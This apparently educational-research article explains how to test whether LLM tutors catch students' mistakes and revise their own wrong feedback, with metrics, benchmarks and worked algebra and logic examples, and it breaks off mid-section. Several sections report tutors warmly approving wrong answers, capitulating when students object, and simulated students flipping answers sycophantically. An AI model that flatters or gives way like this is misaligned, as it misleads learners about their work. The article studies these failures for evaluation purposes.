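# Testing whether LLM tutors find students' mistakes and correct their own feedback, and how to read the results

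## What is being tested when an AI tutor finds errors and revises its feedback

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. An LLM tutor is one that responds to a student's work with feedback, hints or questions. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy offers alongside its practice exercises, is one of the best known. A student types an answer or a few lines of working, the tutor replies, and the student can write back.

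An AI tutor can misjudge a student's work, either by accepting a mistake or by objecting to something correct. It can then fail to recognise or fix its wrong feedback when the student questions it or when it is prompted to check. Researchers have built tests for both failures, mostly in mathematics, logic and programming, where the right answers can be established in advance. Results from those subjects may not carry over to essay writing or history.

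### From written-out rules to generated replies

Computer tutors existed decades before language models, and the older kind are usually called intelligent tutoring systems. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes these systems as two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and can select the next problem. The inner loop runs once per student step and can give feedback and hints. A later review, *The Diagnosing Behaviour of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found that every system it covered judges whether a step is correct, and that mathematics tutors diagnose common errors more often than programming tutors do.

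Those judgements came from experts, who wrote out the problems, the rules for valid steps and the mistakes they expected. Andes, a physics tutor for undergraduates at the US Naval Academy, combined such rules with a computer algebra system that verified each step. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) credits Andes with improving learning but describes systems of its kind as expensive and brittle: the designer had to foresee the odd cases, and students could not write freely. *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) cites an estimate that one hour of instruction required 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled labour. Better authoring tools later reduced this labour, and some systems could recognise several strategies for one problem.

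The labour of building older-style tutors made them reliable. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five ChatGPT models against one such tutor, for college algebra, because it solved its own problems correctly every time.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a single prompt is enough to build a fluent LLM tutor. Such a tutor will respond to almost anything a student types, but it generates each judgement on the spot, so no expert has approved the verdict before the student reads it. Putting the correct answer into the prompt helps, but the tutor must still compare that answer with what the student wrote. Gupta and colleagues found models rejecting correct answers even when they had been given the solution, sometimes over differences as small as √4 versus 2.

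### One exchange, four abilities

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. She multiplies out the bracket and writes 3x − 4 = 18, then 3x = 22, then x = 22/3. Her first line is wrong because the 3 multiplies the 4 as well. It should read 3x − 12 = 18, which leads to x = 10. Her other two lines follow correctly from her first.

The tutor marks the student's answer incorrect and writes that she should have subtracted 4 from both sides, getting 3x = 14. She objects that she added 4 because the left side has a minus 4, and she asks the tutor to check. The tutor then sends a second message.

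This short exchange calls on four abilities:

- **Judging the work.** The tutor was right that the solution contains an error. This is student-error detection, and a tutor can manage it by comparing 22/3 with a stored answer of 10, without following a line of the working.
- **Locating the error.** Here the tutor failed. It blamed a sound step and passed over the bracket. Error location means naming the first wrong step, so it requires the tutor to follow the working.
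- **Recognising that its own feedback was wrong.** This is own-error detection, and only the second message can show it.
- **Repairing the feedback.** The second message has to send the student back to the bracket, or at least ask her something that leads there.

Detecting one's own error and repairing the feedback are easy to confuse, but the tutor's second message can show one without the other. Suppose the tutor concedes that adding 4 was correct and then accepts x = 22/3. It has recognised its mistake about the step but made a worse one, because the student now leaves with a wrong answer that the tutor has approved. If the tutor instead asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies, without mentioning its earlier advice, the student gets good guidance, but a tester who searches the message for an admission of error will find none. An apology followed by the same advice in new words would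 pass that search without helping the student.

The student was right about the step but wrong about the solution, so the tutor should agree about the step and still say that the solution is wrong. If the tutor's first message had correctly pointed to the bracket, a similar objection would have tested for capitulation, which means giving up a correct judgement because a student presses for agreement.

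### Two meanings of "error detection"

Researchers use "error detection" to mean both finding the student's mistakes and finding the tutor's own. A high score on one task is weak evidence about performance on the other.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model is less likely to correct an error when it appears to be the model's own. It places an identically worded error, such as an arithmetic slip, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Only the apparent author changes, so if the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Tsui measures the gap by dividing the success rate for errors in the model's reply by the rate for errors in the user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the model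 never corrects an error presented as its own.

Across 14 open-source models, the average gap was 64.5%. None of these were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In reasoning models, the gap was small and sometimes negative. Many of today's models are reasoning models, so 64.5% is not a reliable estimate for a current tutor. Tsui also warns that the figure comes from planted errors and does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When he took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

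That last result points to a difficulty that better models do not remove. A tutor's own errors are a biased sample of work to check, because they are the cases it has already got wrong. It often got them wrong by misreading the student, and it may well misread her again.

### Counting right and wrong judgements

Most detection scores come from a grid with four cells. A tutor might review 100 student solutions, 40 of which contain an error, and either flag or accept each one. A "positive" is a solution that the tutor flags as having an error.

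| | Tutor flags an error | Tutor accepts the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work is wrong (40) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Work is right (60) | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

The tutor treated wrong work as valid in the 10 false negatives (over-validation) and valid work as wrong in the 6 false positives (over-rejection). Over-rejection is a particular risk when a student uses a method the tutor did not expect, such as solving 3(x − 4) = 18 by first dividing both sides by 3.

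Precision is the share of flags that were deserved, 30 out of 36, or 0.83. Recall is the share of wrong solutions that the tutor caught, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.79. It falls closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a tutor cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant mistakes.

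This F1 ignores the 54 correct solutions that the tutor rightly accepted. To include them, the tester calculates a second F1 with correct work as the thing to find (0.87 here). Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.83. It is useful in a strong class, where simple accuracy can be misleading. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a tutor that approves everything scores 90% on simple accuracy, but its F1 for errors is 0 and its macro F1 is about 0.47.

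Precision also depends on the share of solutions that are wrong. The tutor in the table catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct work. If only 100 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, the same tutor makes 75 correct flags and 90 incorrect ones, and its precision drops from 0.83 to 0.45.

The same grid works for testing whether a tutor detects its own errors, with the tutor's messages in place of the student's solutions. But the tutor in the table made only 16 wrong judgements in 100, so a test of whether it recognises them has just 16 cases. Testers who want more must collect far more student work or plant the errors, as Tsui did.

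### A correct verdict is not yet good feedback

A tutor that replied "wrong, x = 10" to the algebra student would score perfectly in the grid but teach her very little. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) therefore rates replies on eight dimensions. Four of them directly concern errors: whether the tutor identifies the mistake, whether it points to the right place, whether it offers relevant guidance, and whether it reveals the final answer. The desired result for the last is "no", at least early in the conversation.

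This makes scoring harder, because a tutor that rightly withholds the answer may also not say whether the student's work is correct. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) includes a sample conversation about fencing a rectangular yard with a gate. The learner's first equation is wrong. The tutor begins its reply with "You're off to a great start" and then asks what the perimeter would be with no gate, without saying that the equation is incorrect. Two questions later, the learner writes the correct equation.

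Under the scoring guide in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a tutor can identify an error implicitly, but a bare "Nice try" doesn't count. The fencing reply probably passes because of its question, though a judge (the person or model scoring the message) could easily record over-validation because of its praise. The developers had also given the tutor the correct equation in this example, so its success shows little about how well it would judge the work unaided.

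A dialogue can also rate highly as tutoring and still contain errors. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, evaluators played students in 150 dialogues with the five ChatGPT models. Two reviewers rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, on a rubric that covered clarity, feedback, scaffolding, strategies and encouragement. They found only 56.6% free of errors, although the final answer was right in 88.6%. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages no longer apply. The study still shows test designers that rating tutoring quality, checking the final answer and checking every message are three different measurements.

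### From one good reply to lasting learning

An accurate, well-judged reply may still leave the student no better at algebra a month later. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of LLM tutoring, drawn from a literature search through August 2026, and placed each on a five-level ladder by the strongest claim about learners that it supports. The middle column below applies their levels to the algebra student.

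| Evidence | What it would look like here | Studies reaching at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| E1: a component or response works | The tutor flags 3x − 4 = 18 | 88 |
| E2: the teaching is of good quality | Raters approve of how the reply guides her to the bracket | 76 |
| E3: task or interaction behaviour changes | She corrects the line herself | 27 |
| E4: real learners make measured gains | Students like her do better on a test afterwards | 10 |
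| E5: the learning transfers or lasts | The gain holds weeks later, or on a new kind of problem | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 87.5% evaluated pedagogy in some way beyond checking answers, while 38.6% included a downstream outcome for the learner or the task, which can be as modest as finishing the exercise. Of those 34 studies, 10 measured human learning. Adak and colleagues caution against reading these counts as failure rates, because researchers who build a better error detector need not claim that anybody learned more, and a careful E2 study can be better research than a weak E4 one.

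A wider review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shortage. Only 20 of the more than 800 papers it identified as relevant to AI in schools had strong causal evidence.

Tests of detection and revision mostly sit on the two lowest levels, and it is uncertain whether success there carries over to the higher ones. The fencing experiment reached E4. Asher and colleagues randomly assigned 400 adults to four kinds of feedback. Learners whose tutor questioned them after each mistake corrected 64% of their errors in the conversation. They then scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the practised skills than learners who read explanations, a modest gain that only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). They had no detectable advantage on questions that went beyond those skills. Explaining the learner's own specific error showed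 no measurable benefit over a generic explanation of the right answer. This weakens the case for relying on diagnosis alone, although the specific explanation was added to the generic one and so may have been redundant.

In schools, how much an AI tutor can help depends heavily on whether students write to it at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with the tutor set to coach students rather than give answers. Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a gain similar to that from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which give the tutor very little working to check for errors.

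## Choosing the student work and deciding what counts as a mistake

Before running a tutor, a tester needs a collection of student work and a reference key that records which answers are right or wrong. The work can come from real students, from correct solutions with errors planted in them, or from simulated students, which are language models playing the learner. Real work is the most convincing but takes the longest to prepare. Simulated students are quick and cheap, but they tend to make a tutor look better than it is.

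### Where the work comes from

Students skip lines, use odd notation and often write almost nothing, and only real student work reflects how common each habit is. But schools have to protect this work, a competent person has to mark it, and some of it makes no sense outside its original lesson. Maurya and colleagues used only 60 conversations from Bridge, a set of 700 between human tutors and elementary-school pupils. Their test was text-only, so it left out the many conversations that refer to pictures.

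A tester who plants an error knows exactly which misconception produced it. For example, applying the rule "subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column" to 82 − 25 gives 63. The drawback is that the tester, not a class of students, decides which mistakes occur and how often. Asking a language model to invent the mistakes doesn't solve this. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-4's bugs with students' bugs, in which GPT-4's mix of errors was implausible until researchers told it which errors are common and how often each occurs. The tester therefore still needs data on real students.

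A tester who plants an error in a solution has to carry it through the later lines, as a student would. Suppose a correct solution of 3(x − 4) = 18 ends with x = 10, and the tester changes its second line to 3x − 4 = 18. The final answer should then become x = 22/3. If the tester leaves it as x = 10, the solution contradicts itself, and a tutor can catch the contradiction without understanding the bracket.

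A fixed page of student work is enough to test whether a tutor detects and locates a mistake. Testing a whole conversation requires someone to answer the tutor. Simulated students are tempting for this because a model can hold a thousand conversations overnight and play the same learner for every tutor.

### How closely simulated students match real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students directly with real ones. They took chats between trained human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, and had language models write each student message from the conversation up to that point. Where the real student had made an error, they checked whether the simulated student made the same one.

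Models imitating students rarely made the same error as the real student. Models that were only prompted to act like a student matched the real error about 1% to 3% of the time, and models trained on real student messages matched it 5% to 8% of the time. One model was given a summary of the conversation it was imitating, including what the student got wrong, and matched the error only 19% of the time.

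These numbers look worse than they are, because nobody can predict exactly which mistake a particular child will make next, and a simulated student could make a different one that is just as realistic. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the best achievable score. Two of their other findings matter more for testing tutors. The prompted models gave correct answers too often, which leaves the tutor fewer mistakes to find. They also wrote too much. Real students averaged about 4 words per message, while a model that had seen an example conversation averaged about 11, in tidy grammar. A tutor that can follow an 11-word explanation may do worse with a message like "is it 50". In a study that *StudentSim* (2026) summarises, teachers also found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one message to the next.

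A harder requirement is that a simulated student should hold on to its misconception until the tutor addresses it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven language models for this. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer because of a known misconception, and then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- targeted feedback, which addressed that misconception;
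- misaligned feedback, which addressed a different but plausible one;
- generic feedback, which told the student only that the answer was wrong.

Do and colleagues measured how often the student switched to the correct answer under each kind (F_T, F_M and F_G) and combined the rates into a Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student who changes her answer only when the tutor has understood her would score close to 1, while one who changes it after any objection would score 0. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer 73% of the time after targeted feedback, 68% after misaligned feedback and 59% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.09. GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger model, changed its answer at least 93% of the time after each type of feedback and scored 0.02. No model scored above 0.14, even when instructed to consider whether the feedback was relevant, probably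 because the models could already solve the problems and did so when the tutor objected.

The common shortcut of counting the student's correction as proof that the tutor found the mistake would therefore give nearly full credit to a tutor that diagnosed the wrong one. Do and colleagues did not run the same protocol with children. Some children would also fix a slip on hearing "that's wrong", so the right target for a realistic student is probably below 1, but it is hard to believe that it is as low as 0.02. Further training raised one small model's score by 0.56 on arithmetic, but by less than half as much on Eedi's questions.

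Adak and colleagues list five ways simulated students can distort a test, all of which make the tutor look better than it is. These include feigned confusion, answers that leak from the model's own knowledge, and a simulator that shares its preferences with the model doing the scoring. Adak and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they validated about a simulator, against what, and for which use, because a simulator that ranks questions by difficulty quite well may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions. For the tests discussed here, simulated students are a reasonable way to provoke a tutor into making errors, but a poor way to show that its feedback worked.

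### MRBench and the missing correct answers

Much of the research on LLM tutors relies on MRBench, the benchmark that Maurya and colleagues built to try out their eight rating dimensions. Its 192 short mathematics dialogues are the 60 from Bridge and 132 from MathDial, a collection in which human teachers tutored a language model playing the student. More than two-thirds of the dialogues in MRBench therefore have a simulated student.

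Each dialogue stops just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Maurya and colleagues had seven language models write the tutor's next message and added replies from human tutors, for a total of 1,596 replies. Four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the replies. For mistake identification, they used "yes", "no", or "to some extent" if it was unclear whether the tutor had noticed the mistake, and the main score counts only "yes".

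To check that the labels didn't depend on who assigned them, Maurya and colleagues used kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a pilot, all four annotators labelled the same eight dialogues and reached a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.65. In the main round, pairs of annotators both labelled 40 of the 192 dialogues, and their kappa averaged 0.71. Researchers usually call such values substantial. Both figures cover all eight dimensions, including tone and whether the reply sounds human, so neither measures how well the annotators agreed about mistakes alone.

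The larger problem is that MRBench has no dialogues in which the student is simply right. A tutor that answered everything with "That's not right, check it again" could score close to 100% on mistake identification, because every dialogue contains a mistake or at least some confusion. The best models in the study scored 94%. This tutor would do badly on locating the mistake and on guidance, so it wouldn't get the best overall results, but its identification score would be meaningless.

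If the set contains no correct work, the false-positive cell of the four-cell grid is always empty, so any tutor that flags anything has a precision of 1. The tutor that always objects also has a recall and F1 of 1. If the tester adds 192 correct solutions, that tutor's precision drops to 0.5, its F1 for errors to 0.67 and its macro F1 to 0.33.

In MRBench, expert human tutors got a "yes" for mistake identification on only 76% of dialogues, compared with 94% for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been better at spotting mistakes, or it may just have been more willing to announce them, while the experts were subtler. Dialogues in which the student's answer is correct would help to separate these explanations. The BEA 2025 shared task, a competition to score tutor replies automatically, reused MRBench and so has the same limitation.

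*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* includes correct student solutions so that its tutor does not always assume an error, and it reports factual accuracy separately for wrong and correct student work. One version, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, was given only the conversation. After a first stage of training, 21.5% of its replies to wrong work and 69.1% of its replies to correct work were free of factual errors. The second stage trained it to prefer better replies over worse ones, using only examples in which the student was wrong. Accuracy on wrong work rose to 42.2%, but accuracy on correct work fell to 54.1%, a drop that a test containing only wrong work would have missed.

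A test containing only incorrect student work would have shown the near doubling but not the decline. The decline was much smaller (78.1% to 76.2%) in a version that also received the correct solution and was told whether the student was right. These figures cover factual errors of every kind, as judged by GPT-5, so they are not rates of over-rejection, but they show that a tutor can get better at responding to incorrect work while getting worse at responding to correct work.

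### Marking the first wrong step

To test whether a tutor can locate a mistake, the answer key must record where the mistake is, as well as whether the solution is right or wrong. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, built an early dataset that records this for 1,002 step-by-step solutions to word problems. Teachers marked the first wrong step in each solution, with a reference solution available. They ignored later errors because these often follow from the first, and marking them would have led to more disagreement. A second person marked 10% of the solutions, and agreement (kappa) was 0.75.

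The added detail exposed a weakness that judging whole solutions alone would have missed. GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, scored an F1 of 0.59 at judging whether whole solutions were correct, and 0.97 when its prompt included a reference solution. Even with the reference solution, it scored only 0.61 at naming the first wrong step.

No student wrote any of these solutions. For the wrong ones, the researchers sampled 50 GPT-3.5 attempts at each problem and kept the most common incorrect solution. Daheim and colleagues explain that real student data is sensitive, and note that students may skip steps or use looser notation. The correct solutions are rephrased versions of the reference solutions, so they always follow the expected method. A tutor that rejects every unfamiliar method could still do well on them, and part of that 0.97 may come from matching a solution with its own paraphrase.

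### Three kinds of answer that are hard to mark

The first is a valid solution by an unusual route. A student has to work out 1000 − 647 and writes 999 − 646 = 353. She has taken 1 from both numbers to avoid borrowing, which leaves the difference unchanged. A tutor that checks for the column method may treat this as a copying error. The key should mark her work correct, and whoever writes it has to check that each step is justified, even if it doesn't resemble the model answer. Automated comparison is risky here. One method that Daheim and colleagues tried lines up the student's steps with those of a reference solution and lists which are missing and which are extra. It could list her sound step as extra and the expected borrowing as missing.

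A student can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. For example, a student asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two 6s and get 1/4. The answer is correct by luck, since the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. An answer key with one verdict per item would misdescribe this work, so the key needs two entries, "answer correct" and "reasoning wrong at the cancelling step". A tutor that replies "Correct, well done" passes the test of answer checking but fails to detect the student's error.

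Half-right answers cause the most disagreement. Suppose the question is to solve x² = 9 and the student writes x = 3. That is true but incomplete, because x = −3 also works. Replying "Correct!" would be over-validation, and replying "No, that's wrong" would be over-rejection. A good reply accepts 3 and asks whether any other number works. If x is the side of a square, however, 3 is the complete answer, so the answer key has to fit the exact question. The simplest approach is to label such items "incomplete", write down in advance which replies will count as correct, and report the results separately. MRBench's "to some extent" label doesn't help here because it describes the tutor's reply, not the student's answer.

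### When "not applicable" depends on the tutor

Testers often leave out cases to which a measure doesn't apply. For example, they can't score whether the tutor recognised a mistake if the student didn't make one. These exclusions change the denominator of the score, so they should depend only on what the student wrote.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. The benchmark tests whether LLM tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally well. One language model plays a struggling student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a second labels each tutor message. To check the second model, three people labelled 180 messages by hand, using a codebook that Zhao and colleagues wrote.

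The codebook's rule for mistake recognition is sound. A message scores 1 if the tutor responds to the student's error and 0 if the tutor ignores or accepts it. The "not applicable" code covers only cases in which the student made no mistake or made no claim to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues also close the loophole in MRBench by scoring a request such as "Can you go through your steps again?" as 0, because it doesn't target the error.

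The rule for tone, meaning whether the tutor corrects the student gently or bluntly, is different because the tutor's own behaviour affects which cases count. It excludes student answers that are "partially correct in a way the tutor does not flag". If 20 answers are half right, a tutor that flags all 20 and is gentle in 15 scores 75%. A tutor that flags only 4, all gently, scores 100% because the other 16 are excluded. If the same rule applied to mistake recognition, a tutor's failure to flag these answers would not lower its score.

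The flaw probably did little harm in this case, because the instructions for the labelling model, which produced the benchmark's scores, omit the exclusion and tie tone only to whether the student made a mistake. But the model sees the tutor's reply when it judges whether there was a mistake. If the tutor warmly accepts a wrong answer, the model may be more likely to judge the answer correct and drop the case. How often this happens is unknown, but a key written beforehand would prevent it.

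The two sets of instructions also differ on hesitant students. Under the codebook, a student who wavers without choosing an answer has made a mistake, but the labelling model is told not to count uncertainty alone as a mistake. The codebook is also ambiguous about the 16/64 student, because it counts a "procedurally incorrect" conclusion as a mistake but a correct conclusion as no mistake.

Even a clear rule can be applied generously. In one of the hand-labelled conversations, a student asked to name a state of water between liquid and gas suggests steam. The tutor begins "Exactly! You're on the right track" and asks another question about temperature and pressure. The human and model labellers both credit the tutor with recognising the mistake, although a student could easily conclude from this reply that steam was right.

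### The minimum for a sound test set

A test set for detection and location should have at least the following:

- **Real student work at its core.** Planted errors can fill in mistakes that are important but rare. The tester should record where each item came from and report results for each source, because a tutor may do well only on the artificial ones.
- **Plenty of correct work, some of it by unexpected routes.** Small numbers are weak evidence here. If a tutor wrongly flags none of 60 correct solutions, its true rate of false alarms could still be about 5%. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 solutions without a single false alarm.
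- **A full entry in the key for every item:** whether the answer is right, whether the reasoning is right, the first wrong step if there is one, and the replies that will count as correct where a plain verdict won't do.
- **Two people who mark independently** before any tutor sees the work. They should have the exact wording of the question, and the tester should report their agreement on mistakes separately from their agreement on anything else. Items on which they cannot agree belong in a separate group, since a tutor can't fairly lose points where two competent markers differ.
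- **Exclusion rules that someone could apply with the tutor's replies covered up.**

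## Measuring whether the tutor finds the student's mistake

With a reference key ready, the tester shows the tutor every item, notes whether it flags or accepts the work and which step it blames, and compares these notes with the key. Three rates then describe the result:

- Over-validation rate = wrong solutions that the tutor accepts / all wrong solutions
- Over-rejection rate = correct solutions that the tutor flags / all correct solutions
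- Location accuracy = wrong solutions in which the tutor names the first wrong step / all wrong solutions

The tutor in the four-cell grid accepted 10 of 40 wrong solutions, an over-validation rate of 25%, and rejected 6 of 60 correct ones, an over-rejection rate of 10%. Suppose it named the right step in 18 of the 30 wrong solutions it flagged. Its location accuracy is then 18 out of 40, or 45%. Dividing by 30 would give 60%, but that leaves out the ten wrong solutions the tutor missed, and a tutor could raise its score by flagging only the obvious cases.

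Over-validation leaves a student believing her mistake is correct, so she has no reason to look at it again. Over-rejection makes a student who was right look for a mistake that isn't there, and she may give up a good method. When the tutor blames the wrong step, the student may change a correct line and keep the wrong one. The algebra student would do this if she stopped adding 4 and left her bracket unchanged.

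A tutor can bring either of the first two rates to zero by giving every student the same verdict, so testers should always report the two together.

### How many flags are justified

How far a teacher can trust a flag depends on the tutor's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. Neither the catch rate nor the false-flag rate measures this. Precision falls when fewer students are wrong. For example, if a tutor catches 90% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones, its precision will be lower on 1,000 answers from a strong class than on 1,000 from a struggling one.

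| | Strong class: 100 wrong | Struggling class: 500 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 90 | 450 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Precision (share of flags that are justified) | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The tutor is equally good in both classes, but in the strong class half of the students it corrects were right. Its approval is worth more there, however, since only about 1 in 80 accepted answers is wrong, against 1 in 10 in the struggling class. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers the tutor catches and r its over-rejection rate, then

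precision = w × c / (w × c + (1 − w) × r)

In the strong class, the tutor would have to cut its over-rejection rate from 10% to about 1% for 90% of its flags to be justified.

The same arithmetic applies when developers monitor a finished product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated checks on the output of MagicSchool, an educational AI product. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough for false alarms to outnumber them.

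Many detection tests use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. This is a sensible way to estimate the two error rates, but it overstates precision and F1 for a class that gets most answers right. A school can recalculate precision and F1 from the error rates and its own share of wrong answers.

### A logic benchmark with three kinds of step

Most tests divide student work into right and wrong. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a third category for valid steps that don't bring the student closer to the goal. Its subject was propositional logic, in which students use named rules to derive new statements from given ones until they reach a conclusion. There are usually several valid routes to it.

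Yasir and colleagues took 516 partly finished proofs from the logs of a tutoring system in an undergraduate course. The logs didn't record the students' reasoning, so seven language models played the student. For each proof, each model wrote the next step, the rule it used, the statements it applied the rule to, and an explanation.

The reference key was a graph of the valid steps from each point in each proof. A step was *optimal* if it lay on an expert's path and shortened the remaining proof by one step, *valid-alternative* if it was valid but didn't shorten the proof, and *incorrect* if it wasn't in the graph. A true statement with the wrong rule attached also counted as incorrect, so the key would catch a correct result reached by invalid reasoning, like that of a student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

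Yasir and colleagues call the graph exhaustive, but one of its rules, Addition, lets a student go from "P" to "P or Q" for any Q. No finite graph can contain every such step. Unless the tutoring system limited the choice of Q, the key could mark some valid steps as incorrect.

The same seven models then acted as tutors under three conditions. In the first, the tutor received only the optimal next step. In the second, it also received the rule and the statements that justified that step. In the third, it received all of this plus the first tutor's feedback, which it had to review and then improve or replace. Running seven models on 516 proofs under three conditions produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

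On optimal steps, the models scored an F1 of 94% to 99%. This was an easy task, because the prompt included the optimal step and the models only had to match the student's step to it. F1 ranged from 0% to 76% on valid-alternative steps and from 4% to 55% on incorrect steps.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted as valid | F1 on incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 40–42% |
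| o3 | 41% | 30% | 38–40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% | 4–9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% | 9–19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 28% | 7–12% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% | 9–15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (fewer than 50 cases) | 91% | 6% | 45–55% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted most steps, right or wrong, while Llama 3 rejected nearly every step that differed from the expert's. Llama 3 therefore got the best F1 on incorrect steps, although it would be a poor tutor for students who solve problems their own way. All seven models are now old, so the table is more useful for showing that averages can hide such biases than for judging current tutors.

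The rejection rates also have a smaller denominator than the over-rejection rate defined above, because they leave out optimal steps. The benchmark contained 1,189 optimal steps and 816 valid alternatives. A tutor that rejected 40% of the alternatives and none of the optimal steps would have an over-rejection rate of about 16% across all correct work.

### Whose mistakes the models were judging

Yasir and colleagues found that the choice of model explained over 95% of the variance in performance, while the amount of information in the prompt explained less than 1%. They concluded that the failures come from the models rather than from missing information. The number of pairs is a reason to doubt this conclusion.

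If all seven tutors had judged the work of all seven simulated students, there would be 516 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 75,852 pairs. The reported 10,836 fits only if each model judged the steps it had written itself. The paper's statement that the design avoids bias from "mismatched model pairs" supports this, as does its breakdown by type of step, which lists 3,624 steps, close to the 3,612 that seven models would write for 516 proofs.

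Each row of the table therefore describes a different model judging different solutions. A model that is good at logic makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it makes are probably subtler and harder to catch. Some of the variance attributed to the choice of model may come from differences in the solutions.

The design also mixes detecting a student's errors with detecting the model's own. Every incorrect step in a tutor's test was one that the same model had just proposed as the best available. Tsui's experiment suggests that this can matter a lot. When he presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught at most about a tenth of them. Unlike Tsui's models, the logic tutors had the correct step in their prompt, but they may still have tended to accept their own faulty explanations. A fairer comparison would give every tutor the same solutions, preferably ones that none of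 the tutors wrote.

The published rates are also hard to reconcile. If Qwen accepted 28% of incorrect steps, it should have caught the other 72%. With recall that high, an F1 of 12% or less would mean that over 90% of its flags were false, which could happen only if incorrect steps were very rare, but the benchmark had 1,619 of them. More likely, the acceptance rate counts only incorrect steps labelled "valid alternative" and omits those the model labelled fully correct. In that case, over-validation was worse than the table shows.

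### When a second tutor reviews the first

Adding a reviewer barely changed the scores for most models. When the reviewer replaced the first tutor, F1 on incorrect steps rose from 9% to 19% for DeepSeek but moved by three points or fewer for the other six models.

Yasir and colleagues' examples show one way this happens. A simulated student starts from "not (not-G and B)", cancels the two "nots" and gets "G and B". This is invalid because the outer "not" applies to the whole bracket. The first tutor praises the use of double negation. The reviewer, which is given the correct step, calls the attempt good and suggests trying De Morgan's law, the rule that does apply, before using double negation. The hint is useful, but neither the tutor nor the reviewer tells the student that her step was wrong.

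Yasir and colleagues report that reviewers often repeated an error the first tutor had missed, but they give no count. The reviewer was the same model with a different prompt, and it read the first tutor's praise before judging the work itself. The result is evidence against that setup, but we can infer much less from it about a reviewer that uses another model or judges the work before seeing the feedback.

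Two human raters scored feedback quality in 100 pairs from each condition. Scores were lowest for identifying the error precisely and for giving the student something to act on. This weakness is separate from wrong labels, since a tutor can correctly label a step as incorrect and then write two encouraging sentences that never mention what is wrong.

### Finding the first wrong step

Logic tutors in that study had to classify a single step. In a longer solution the tutor has to search for the error, and Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on this. They used the 1,002 incorrect solutions to grade-school word problems from Daheim and colleagues' dataset, and 2,077 incorrect solutions to harder problems from a dataset called PRM800K. Each model had to name the first wrong step under three conditions, shown here for GPT-4o:

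| What the model received | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and student's solution | 54% | 39% |
| The same, plus a reference solution | 64% | 44% |
| The same, plus a corrected version of the student's solution | 65% | 49% |
| Random guessing | 18% | 10% |

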